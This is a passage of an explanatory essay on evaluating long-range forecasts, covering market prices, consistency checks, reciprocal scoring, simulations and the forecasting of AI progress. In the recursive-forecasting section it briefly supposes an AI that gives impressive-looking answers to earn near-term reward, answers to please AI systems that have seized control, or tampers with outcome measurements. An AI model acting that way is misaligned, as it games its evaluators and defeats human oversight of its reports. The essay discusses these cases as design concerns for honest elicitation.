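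A price of 10 cents then means that a tenth of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 10%. It doesn't show how far above. If they are certain that the event will happen and everyone else puts the chance just below 10%, the average belief is about 19%. If they put it just above 10% and everyone else puts it at zero, the average is about 1%. For any price *p*, the average belief can be anywhere between

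*p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

Manski notes that prices near zero are very informative about the average belief, because each is compatible with only a narrow range of average beliefs. The range is narrow in percentage points, but for a rare event the ratio matters more. A price of 1 cent is compatible with average beliefs from 0.01% to 1.99%, a factor of almost 200.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders rarely stake everything they have. They first considered traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard way to model caution about large losses. Such a trader with wealth *y* buys

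*y*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

contracts, where a negative number means betting against the event. Purchases are proportional to the gap between belief and price, so demand and supply balance exactly when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth.

They then tried other attitudes to risk. When beliefs varied over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief. The gap was very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents and largest near 0 and 100 cents. They also examined a real price from the eve of the 2004 US presidential election. A contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls showed that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. Under every set of assumptions they tried, traders' average belief was close to 55%.

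This answers Manski's objection convincingly for elections and other questions with middling probabilities, but the objection still partly holds for rare events. The average belief can also be wrong. To reproduce the Kalshi returns, Bürgi and colleagues had to assume that people's average estimate lies about 9% of the way from the true chance toward 50%. Under that assumption, people's average estimate for an event with a true chance of 1% is 5.4%.

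### Bets that nobody can collect

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets. That is reasonable for a football game, but a financial crash makes most people poorer, so some traders would pay more than the fair price for a contract that pays out when they need the money. The price would then be too high an estimate of the probability of a crash, for the same reason that fire insurance costs more than the average loss from fires.

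For the worst catastrophes, the error goes the other way. A reader commenting on the essay on AI resilience asks why anyone would bet real money on human extinction, since a winner couldn't collect. The reader quotes people who bet against extinction for "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". A contract that pays out on extinction is worthless to its owner however likely extinction is, so its price contains almost no information about the risk.

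The problem also affects less extreme questions. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and four-fifths of such disasters would destroy the exchange or the currency. Traders who care only about money they can collect would weigh the 2% chance of a disaster that still lets them get paid against the 90% chance of no disaster. They would price a contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens at 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2 cents, which is less than a quarter of the true risk. A forecaster who correctly said 10% would look too alarmist when scored against that price.

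### The Millennium Prize forecast

Sports markets provide constant feedback. Individual fans may learn little from it, as they did in the season-long experiment by Simmons and colleagues, but bookmakers can use it to improve their models, and bad bettors lose money. The feedback is useful because next season's games resemble last season's.

Progress in AI has been much less stable. Before July 2025, the available feedback on the Millennium Prize Problems was that AI hadn't solved any, and the low forecasts on Metaculus turned out well. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year for 15 years, that is about 6% a year. According to Alexander, leading forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance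 for that year, which was close to what experts had expected.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that these equations can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts it. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

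Suppose an evaluator in summer 2026 didn't want to wait for the answer and scored three forecasters against the 5% crowd forecast. (It wasn't a market price, but ForecastBench's original rule used crowd forecasts in this way.)

| Forecast for 2026 | Squared distance from the crowd's 5% | Brier score after AI solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0016 | 0.980 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.903 |
| 30% | 0.0625 | 0.490 |

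The price-based score ranks the person who said 30% far behind the others, even the person who said 1%, but scoring by the outcome reverses that order.

The event was six times as likely under the 30% forecast as under the 5% forecast, so its occurrence is moderate evidence for the higher forecast. The 30% forecast had the better expected Brier score if the true chance was above 17.5%, the midpoint between the two.

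Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. This kind of error ruins a price-based score because it correlates with the forecasters' disagreements. Anyone who correctly expected faster progress than the crowd would have lost points on one question after another.

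The record is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts of AI benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close, except on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. But the participants were unusual. Most said they worked in or studied AI, usually with five years of experience or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A group that expected slower progress might have done worse. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a special problem with AI forecasts.

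That disagreement is hard to settle with the forecasts made so far, because many misses with a shared cause provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. An evaluator who responded by raising every crowd forecast about AI would be assuming that crowds will make the same error over the next few years.

### Questions that never get a price

Bookmakers price every game in a major league, so their record covers the games people want to know about. Other markets cover the questions that attract traders. Alexander complains that prediction markets have few questions of general interest.

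The large Kalshi sample shows how much the available questions can differ from those that are hard to test. Bürgi and colleagues left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading. Of the rest, 42% had prices only from their closing day, and many concerned things like the next day's temperature in a city. Only 15% traded on each of the last ten days. Even if prices on such questions are well calibrated, that is weak evidence about forecasts on questions that take years to settle.

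Some events never become forecasting questions because nobody thinks of them in time. The essay on AI resilience gives the example of Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner mercenary group, who marched on Moscow in 2023 and then turned back. Its author, who forecasts for a living, had not considered a revolt. Average accuracy on the questions people did write leaves out such surprises, which may include some of the most important events. The essay suggests that geopolitical forecasts become difficult after a few years, and that for AI the limit may be much shorter.

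### Disputed answers

A football game has a final score within hours, but whether AI has "solved a Millennium Prize Problem" depends on the wording of the question. The expert panel's version counts solutions produced with substantial help from AI. The Metaculus question that runs until 2070 requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In OpenAI's project, several mathematicians coordinated the agents, although they did not contribute as subject experts. A question about whether the prize has been awarded would still be open, since nobody had claimed any of the money by 3 December 2026 and OpenAI had said it would not seek it.

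A question's wording can change the right forecast as much as the underlying event does. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will solve a problem this year, and a one-in-three chance that a journal would then publish the proof by December, the right forecast for a question that requires publication is 10%. Comparing that forecast with a 30% market price for a question that requires only a solution would make a consistent forecaster look wrong by 20 points.

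Crowd forecasts on similar questions therefore can't replace each other. On the strict question, Metaculus forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. A crowd of 230 gave a 38% chance on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), which is only about whether AI will solve the next problem.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Apart from match-fixing, a betting line has almost no effect on a game, but a public forecast of disaster may have a large effect on the outcome, as people who want better warnings hope it will. The essay on AI resilience suggests that funders could promise $100 million for emergency measures, to be released when a trusted forecast of some threat reaches 5%, 50% or 75%.

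When a forecast can trigger precautions, there may be no correct number to publish. Suppose a threat has a 16% chance of happening, and funders will pay for precautions that halve it if the published forecast reaches 10%. Publishing 16% releases the money and lowers the chance to 8%, but publishing 8% leaves the chance at 16%. A forecaster who publishes 16% and prevents a disaster will look alarmist to an evaluator who ignores the precautions. The forecaster could avoid this by giving two probabilities, one with the precautions and one without, but only one of them can be scored against an outcome.

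Traders can also have a reason to influence either the event or the price. Page and Clemen cite work showing that a market inside a company may tempt employees to change the outcome they are betting on. Several experiments found that markets resisted price manipulation, but one study reported successful attempts on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by a university. Hanson and Oprea argue in a theoretical paper that manipulators can even make prices more accurate, because other traders profit by betting against them. Their argument assumes traders with money and a reason to bet, and markets on questions about the distant future lack such traders.

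### What still carries over

Several methods from sports betting don't need such favorable conditions. For example, when two forecasters answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare their scores question by question, which cancels out the questions' difficulty. This comparison requires outcomes but no market price. In the Metaculus contests that Wilson describes, it showed a statistically significant lead for the professionals in three of the four held between July 2024 and June 2025.

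Using prices to reduce noise can also work outside sport for ordinary questions. Prices between 20 and 80 cents should be close to traders' average belief, and Page and Clemen found no significant errors in prices close to settlement. An evaluator can also correct a known bias. For example, the curve Page and Clemen fitted to Intrade prices converts a price of 20 cents to a probability of about 16%, which is close to how often events at that price happened.

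That correction is much less reliable for long odds. At a price of 1 cent, the same curve gives a probability of 0.3%, but a more flexible estimate from the same data shows little bias at the very ends of the range. The two methods differ by a factor of about three at the prices that matter most for rare events.

A price has to be right to serve as an answer key, but a biased price can still serve as a baseline. An evaluator measuring how much a forecaster improves on the price only needs to know what it was, because both forecasts are scored against the outcome. On the Millennium question, the person who said 30% improved on the crowd's Brier score by 0.41, even though the price-based score had penalized that forecast. But the evaluator couldn't have calculated that improvement before September 2026, and a question about 2050 may have no outcome for another 24 years.

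## Judging forecasts without an outcome or a good price

Before a distant question settles, an evaluator can score a forecast by comparing it with the forecaster's other answers, the forecaster's later forecasts, other people's forecasts, or events that will happen sooner. The main evidence for any of these methods is how well its scores correlate with accuracy on questions that have already settled.

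### Contradictions between forecasts

If a forecaster gives each candidate in a two-person race a 60% chance of winning, we can tell before the election that at least one of the numbers is wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure such a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it regardless of the outcome.

At those prices, a contract against either candidate costs 40 cents. A trader who buys both pays 80 cents and collects $1 whoever wins. With fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a market in which each trade moves the price. Moving a price from *p* to *p*′ earns ln(*p*′/*p*) dollars if the event happens and ln[(1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)] dollars if it doesn't. The trader's best plan is to move both prices to 50%:

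- The contract on the winner earns ln(0.50/0.60) = −0.182.
- The contract on the loser earns ln(0.50/0.40) = +0.223.

The guaranteed profit of $0.041 is the inconsistency score. For an event with forecast *a* and its opposite with forecast *b*, the general formula is

−2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)],

which is zero when the two add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the level at which the researchers count a check as failed. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from adding up to 100%, but they score 0.057. The measure therefore penalizes contradictions more heavily near 0 and 100%, where forecasts of rare events lie.

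The researchers used ten kinds of check. One, for conditional forecasts, tests whether the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B if A happens equals the chance of both. If someone gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning and a 50% chance of cutting taxes after a win, the chance of both must be 20%, so a forecast of 30% would be inconsistent.

The researchers tested forecasters built on eight language models, using 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 generated automatically from news articles. All the questions had settled, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

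| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations the paper reports for individual checks, so luck probably inflated it. Better models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if consistency measured nothing specific to forecasting. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check seems to measure something beyond general ability. Conditional questions may be informative because they are hard for AI. Alexander reports that about a year before November 2026, AI forecasters did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

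A forecaster can pass the checks without being accurate. For example, answering 50% to every question passes several of them. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the checks they had targeted, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found the same gap with a newer model. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with news search, about events and their opposites, and the two probabilities typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. A language model with no special training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast removed most of the contradictions and improved the score by 9%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning,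 the improvement was under 3%. An evaluator can therefore use contradictions to detect that something is wrong, but needs other information to tell which forecast to change.

Simple checks may also no longer distinguish between the best systems. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 22-point gap, but Yuan and colleagues' system answered each question separately and may have found different evidence each time.

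### Implausible combinations

A set of forecasts can be absurd even if it obeys the laws of probability. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an AI that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. Together, these forecasts imply that if Russia invades any European country other than Ukraine, there is a 7/8 chance that it invades Austria.

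FutureSearch has an AI reviewer look for such combinations in a large set of forecasts and revise the forecasts. It then measures the average number of percentage points by which the reviewer moves each forecast. A lower number means the forecasts were more consistent.

The company applied this to nine AI agents that had answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The questions had already settled, but the agents could search only a copy of the web frozen before the outcomes. The most consistent agent, which needed 0.96 points of revision per question, was also the most accurate. The least consistent needed 2.04 and was the least accurate. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

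The nine agents form 36 pairs. Consistency separated 26 of them by a statistically significant margin, while Brier scores separated 22. This shows that the consistency measure is less noisy, but not that it tracks accuracy, since even an irrelevant measure, such as the average length of the agents' answers, might separate all 36 pairs. The correlation of 0.85 is better evidence, but with nine agents its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.97. Several of the nine are also versions of the same model, so they provide less evidence than nine unrelated systems would.

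The revised forecasts provide a second test. All nine agents' Brier scores improved after revision, four significantly, and the less consistent agents tended to improve more. The reviewer was therefore finding real mistakes, although the largest improvement was only 0.0031.

FutureSearch calls consistency the best available signal for judging agents on long-range questions, but warns against trusting any single number over decades. All of its evidence comes from questions that settled within weeks or months. The company sells AI forecasts, so it benefits if customers accept a quality measure that doesn't require waiting for outcomes.

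Coherent forecasts can also all be wrong if they share one mistaken assumption. FutureSearch argues that this takes effort, because each forecast has to be defensible on its own and all of them have to err in the same direction. But a forecaster who wrongly expects slow progress in AI will give low probabilities to a Millennium Prize solution, high benchmark scores and large revenues, and those forecasts are consistent with each other. If the reviewer also expects slow progress, it has no reason to change any of them.

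Consistency checks can at least expose catastrophe forecasts that don't fit together over time. A constant 1% annual risk adds up to a 21% risk over 24 years. Someone who says 1% for next year and 2% by 2050 must expect the annual risk to fall sharply, and an evaluator can ask why. But someone who says 0.1% a year and 2.4% by 2050 passes the same check even if the true risk is ten times higher.

### Other forecasters as the standard

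Comparing forecasters can reveal errors that you couldn't see in one person's answers alone. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest win the largest prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the method is appealing because if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

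The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three ways of winning a $100 prize. The table shows the median participant's error, in standard deviations from the average of the random-draw group. Lower numbers are better.

| How participants could win | Error of best guess | Error of full range of forecasts |
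|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Coming closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Coming closest to superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |

The two groups with an accuracy incentive did not differ significantly on the best guesses. On the full range, the group that predicted superforecasters did slightly but significantly worse (*p* = 0.03). Both did better than the group with a random draw.

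This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people forecast carefully. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for questions about 2100, because the superforecasters in this experiment were competing to predict real outcomes. On a question that won't be resolved for decades, the two groups would be predicting each other's forecasts.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate pandemic deaths over the next century and win only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modeling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three will always do the careful work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same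 number, only the 500 million outcome remains stable.

As with a biased closing line, even careful forecasters have a reason to hide their beliefs if they think the others are biased. Someone who believes a risk is 30% but expects the other group's median to be 5% can expect to score best by answering 5%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are usually well calibrated, so others have little reason to expect bias. Their reply is less reassuring for questions about AI, where good forecasters have made large errors in the same direction.

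Private information creates a similar problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure report may ignore it if the other group probably hasn't read it. Large teams help because at least one member is more likely to find the report. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters used the method to estimate how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams worked separately, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Both teams started from death forecasts that proved far too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they forecast 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams' agreement was therefore a poor guide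 to the accuracy of their death forecasts, though the policy rankings may still have been useful. Some of the rankings matched later research, but others, such as placing a stay-at-home order first among single policies, did not clearly match it.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the average difference at 15%.

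Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, which asks forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers. This gives them feedback in days. The paper describes reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy scores as highly correlated in the short run. It is unknown whether the people with the best reciprocal scores would also be the most accurate over 50 years.

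### Later forecasts as the standard

Later forecasters usually have more information than earlier ones, which is the main reason for comparing bets with closing lines. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies this idea to a payment system. People forecast one at a time after seeing all earlier forecasts, and after each forecast the market has a fixed chance of ending. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else's payment depends on how much they moved the forecast toward the final one.

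If the previous forecast was *p*, the new one is *q* and the final one is *r*, the payment is

*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

Someone who raises the forecast from 40% to 55% in a market that ends at 60% earns 0.076, even if no one learns what happened. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns zero.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough informed participants, each person does best by reporting honestly if everyone else does. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, reasons perfectly, and gets evidence whose errors are independent. Because of the last assumption, the proof doesn't cover the main danger with AI and catastrophe forecasts, which is that most forecasters make the same mistake.

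*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on settling ordinary prediction markets at their own final prices, since such a contract has no underlying value and its price is a bubble. The survey describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which organizers settled at its final prices after delays. The market had done well, but traders had expected it to settle on real results, so its success is weak evidence of how markets would do without them.

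A proposal from April 2026 keeps the real result but puts it at the end of a chain. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers an AI that cares only about rewards it will receive soon after answering. Such an AI may forecast well a month ahead, but for a question three months away it may give whatever answer looks impressive now. Arun would replace the long forecast with short ones. For an election on 7 November:

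1. On 7 August, the AI predicts what it will say on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it predicts what it will say on 7 October.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election itself.

Each forecast's score depends on the next forecast, and the October forecast's score depends on the result. Suppose the three forecasts are 52%, 58% and 64%, and the candidate wins. With squared error, the penalties are 0.0036, 0.0036 and 0.1296, and the AI learns the first two long before the election.

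The first penalty works much like closing-line value. But closing lines have been tested against many settled games, while the later forecast in the chain comes from the same AI as the earlier one, so it has to be checked against the final result. If the October forecast equals the true expected result, and each earlier forecast equals the expected value of the next, then the August forecast is also right on average.

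Without the final result, the AI could say 90% in August, September and October and get a perfect score on the first two forecasts, whatever the true chance was. An untrustworthy result is just as bad, as in Arun's example of forecasting whether AI systems will seize control from people. If they did, they might also control the forecaster's rewards, so it would have a reason to say whatever they would reward. An AI could also tamper with the measurements people use to judge the result.

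Biases can also build up along the chain. If the AI expects each later forecast to be three points too optimistic and adds another three points of its own, a ten-step chain could end up 30 points too high. Arun expects training to correct this, because each biased forecast produces a visible error at the next step. The AI also has to believe that its developers will score it this way.

The proposal has no experimental results yet. It is meant to get honest answers from an AI that can already forecast, so it wouldn't give the AI knowledge it lacks. And a chain that ends in 2050 still needs a result in 2050. Until then, developers could only hope that training on shorter, completed chains carries over to longer ones.

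### Nearer events as the standard

Some long-range forecasts imply what will happen along the way. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* gives the example of a model that predicts 15,000 flu cases between September and the end of the year. If 10,000 cases occur in September alone, an evaluator can tell three months early that the forecast is almost certainly too low. Medical researchers use interim endpoints in a similar way when a disease takes years to develop.

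Interim endpoints depend on real events, so a forecaster who knows more than the crowd can score better on them. They work best for quantities that build up over time. An evaluator has to design one for each question, and a sudden event such as a nuclear war may have no suitable endpoint.

A looser version uses groups of early warning signs. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock discuss three signs that experts chose in 2015 for a scenario in which AI disrupts office work by about 2040. A good sign should be closely related to the distant event but not to the other signs, so that each adds information. But the strength of a sign's relationship to the distant event must itself be forecast. Suppose a sign has a 60% chance of appearing if the disruption is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. Its appearance should raise a 5% forecast to 9.5%. An evaluator can soon check whether the sign appeared, but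 can't check the 60% and 30% until many such scenarios have played out.

### Worlds that can be replayed

A simulation can supply the missing outcomes. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had hundreds of people forecast events in complex simulations because nobody can rerun real history to see what would have happened otherwise.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) do this for AI with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. They stop each game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report on every civilization. The forecaster then predicts, for example, whether one of them will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and the computer continues the game to determine the answer.

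The evaluator can also copy a saved game, change one thing and play both versions. Lee and colleagues switched a civilization to a republic in one test and gave it 500 gold in another. They could then score forecasts of each change's effects, which is impossible for most real policies.

Rare events are also easier to study, because an evaluator can generate the thousand separate worlds needed to tell a 1% forecast from a 0.1% one. Lee and colleagues report one analysis in which, at the longest horizons, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast. They also propose replaying the same starting position many times, so that evaluators can compare a forecast with an observed frequency instead of a single result.

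The present version is much smaller than that. Its 4,655 yes-or-no questions come from only 11 games, so many outcomes share a cause.

Skill at forecasting the game is related to skill at forecasting real events, but not closely. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between Brier scores in Freeciv and on ForecastBench's dataset questions was 0.43. The game scores had a similar correlation, 0.48, with an index of general AI ability, so the models that did well on both may have been more capable in general. Freeciv also has fixed rules and computer-controlled players that don't adapt as people would. The game can't test whether a forecaster would anticipate a new technology or a kind of conflict that the programmers left out.

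Alexander makes a more modest case for Freeciv. Real events are harder to forecast than events in the game, but questions about causes may be harder than ordinary questions by a similar amount in both settings. If so, Freeciv could show how much accuracy an AI loses when it moves from ordinary questions to questions about causes.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

The simplest substitute is a forecaster's record on questions that have settled. Using that record to judge forecasts of distant events assumes that whoever forecasts best over months will also forecast best over decades. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports cases in which the ranking of forecasters reversed.

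Researchers asked 28 language models to forecast quantities in Freeciv games, such as the future size of a treasury, by giving a range of possible values. At the nearest horizon, more capable models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy. At the farthest horizon, more capable models were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.42 (95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02). More capable models still did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, so a benchmark with only such questions would not have shown this reversal.

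The reversal occurred when a quantity grew faster and faster, then stopped growing. The more capable models recognized the growth but extended it too far, mainly in their highest estimates. The reversal also appeared in forecasts of US measles cases from 1928 to 1962, where the correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks. When forecasting Brazil's late-1980s inflation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but still gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

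These results don't mean that good short-range forecasters are generally worse over long periods. More capable models did better when growth was steady instead of accelerating, even if a crash followed. They also regained their advantage when told that a series showed COVID-19 cases, and where and when it began. But fast growth followed by a possible break is common in epidemics and financial bubbles, and perhaps in AI, where long-range forecasts matter most.

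The best evidence on human forecasters comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the first 38 questions to settle, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

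Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual progress on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
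| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster AI progress made all four results more likely, so they aren't independent. If they were, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The evidence for the experts is much weaker than that. It also doesn't carry over to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The experts had expected 0.60 million, and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

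Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such rules tend to do well on those questions.

The tournament's organizers had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-term risk estimates to trust, but it didn't favor either side. The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

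This means only that accurate forecasters disagreed about long-term risks as much as everyone else did. Whether they judge those risks better remains open, because nobody knows the true risks. A real relationship between skill and risk estimates could also be hard to detect with 38 questions, since luck has a large effect on each person's score. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16, barely detectable with 169 people. More of the tournament's questions settle in 2030. Their results will show whether the people who were accurate over three years stay accurate over eight.

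### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Logically related questions | Contradictions | Forecasts that are coherent but wrong |
| FutureSearch's measure | Many related questions and a competent AI reviewer | Implausible combinations | Mistakes that the reviewer shares |
| Reciprocal scoring | Separate groups that both aim at the truth | Careless or eccentric forecasts | Mistakes that both groups share; it also penalizes people who are right when the others are wrong |
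| Self-resolving markets | Many informed people with independent evidence | Information that later forecasters accept | Mistakes that persist to the final forecast |
| Recursive forecasting | Short steps and a trustworthy final outcome | Failure to anticipate later forecasts | Mistakes repeated at every step until the outcome arrives |
| Interim endpoints | A quantity that builds up, or reliable early signs | Forecasts already off course | Sudden events with no early signs |
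| Simulated worlds | A simulation that resembles the real problem | Poor calibration on rare events and poor judgment of causes | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Near-term record | Enough settled questions on the same subject | Poor short-range forecasting | Skills that matter only over long periods |
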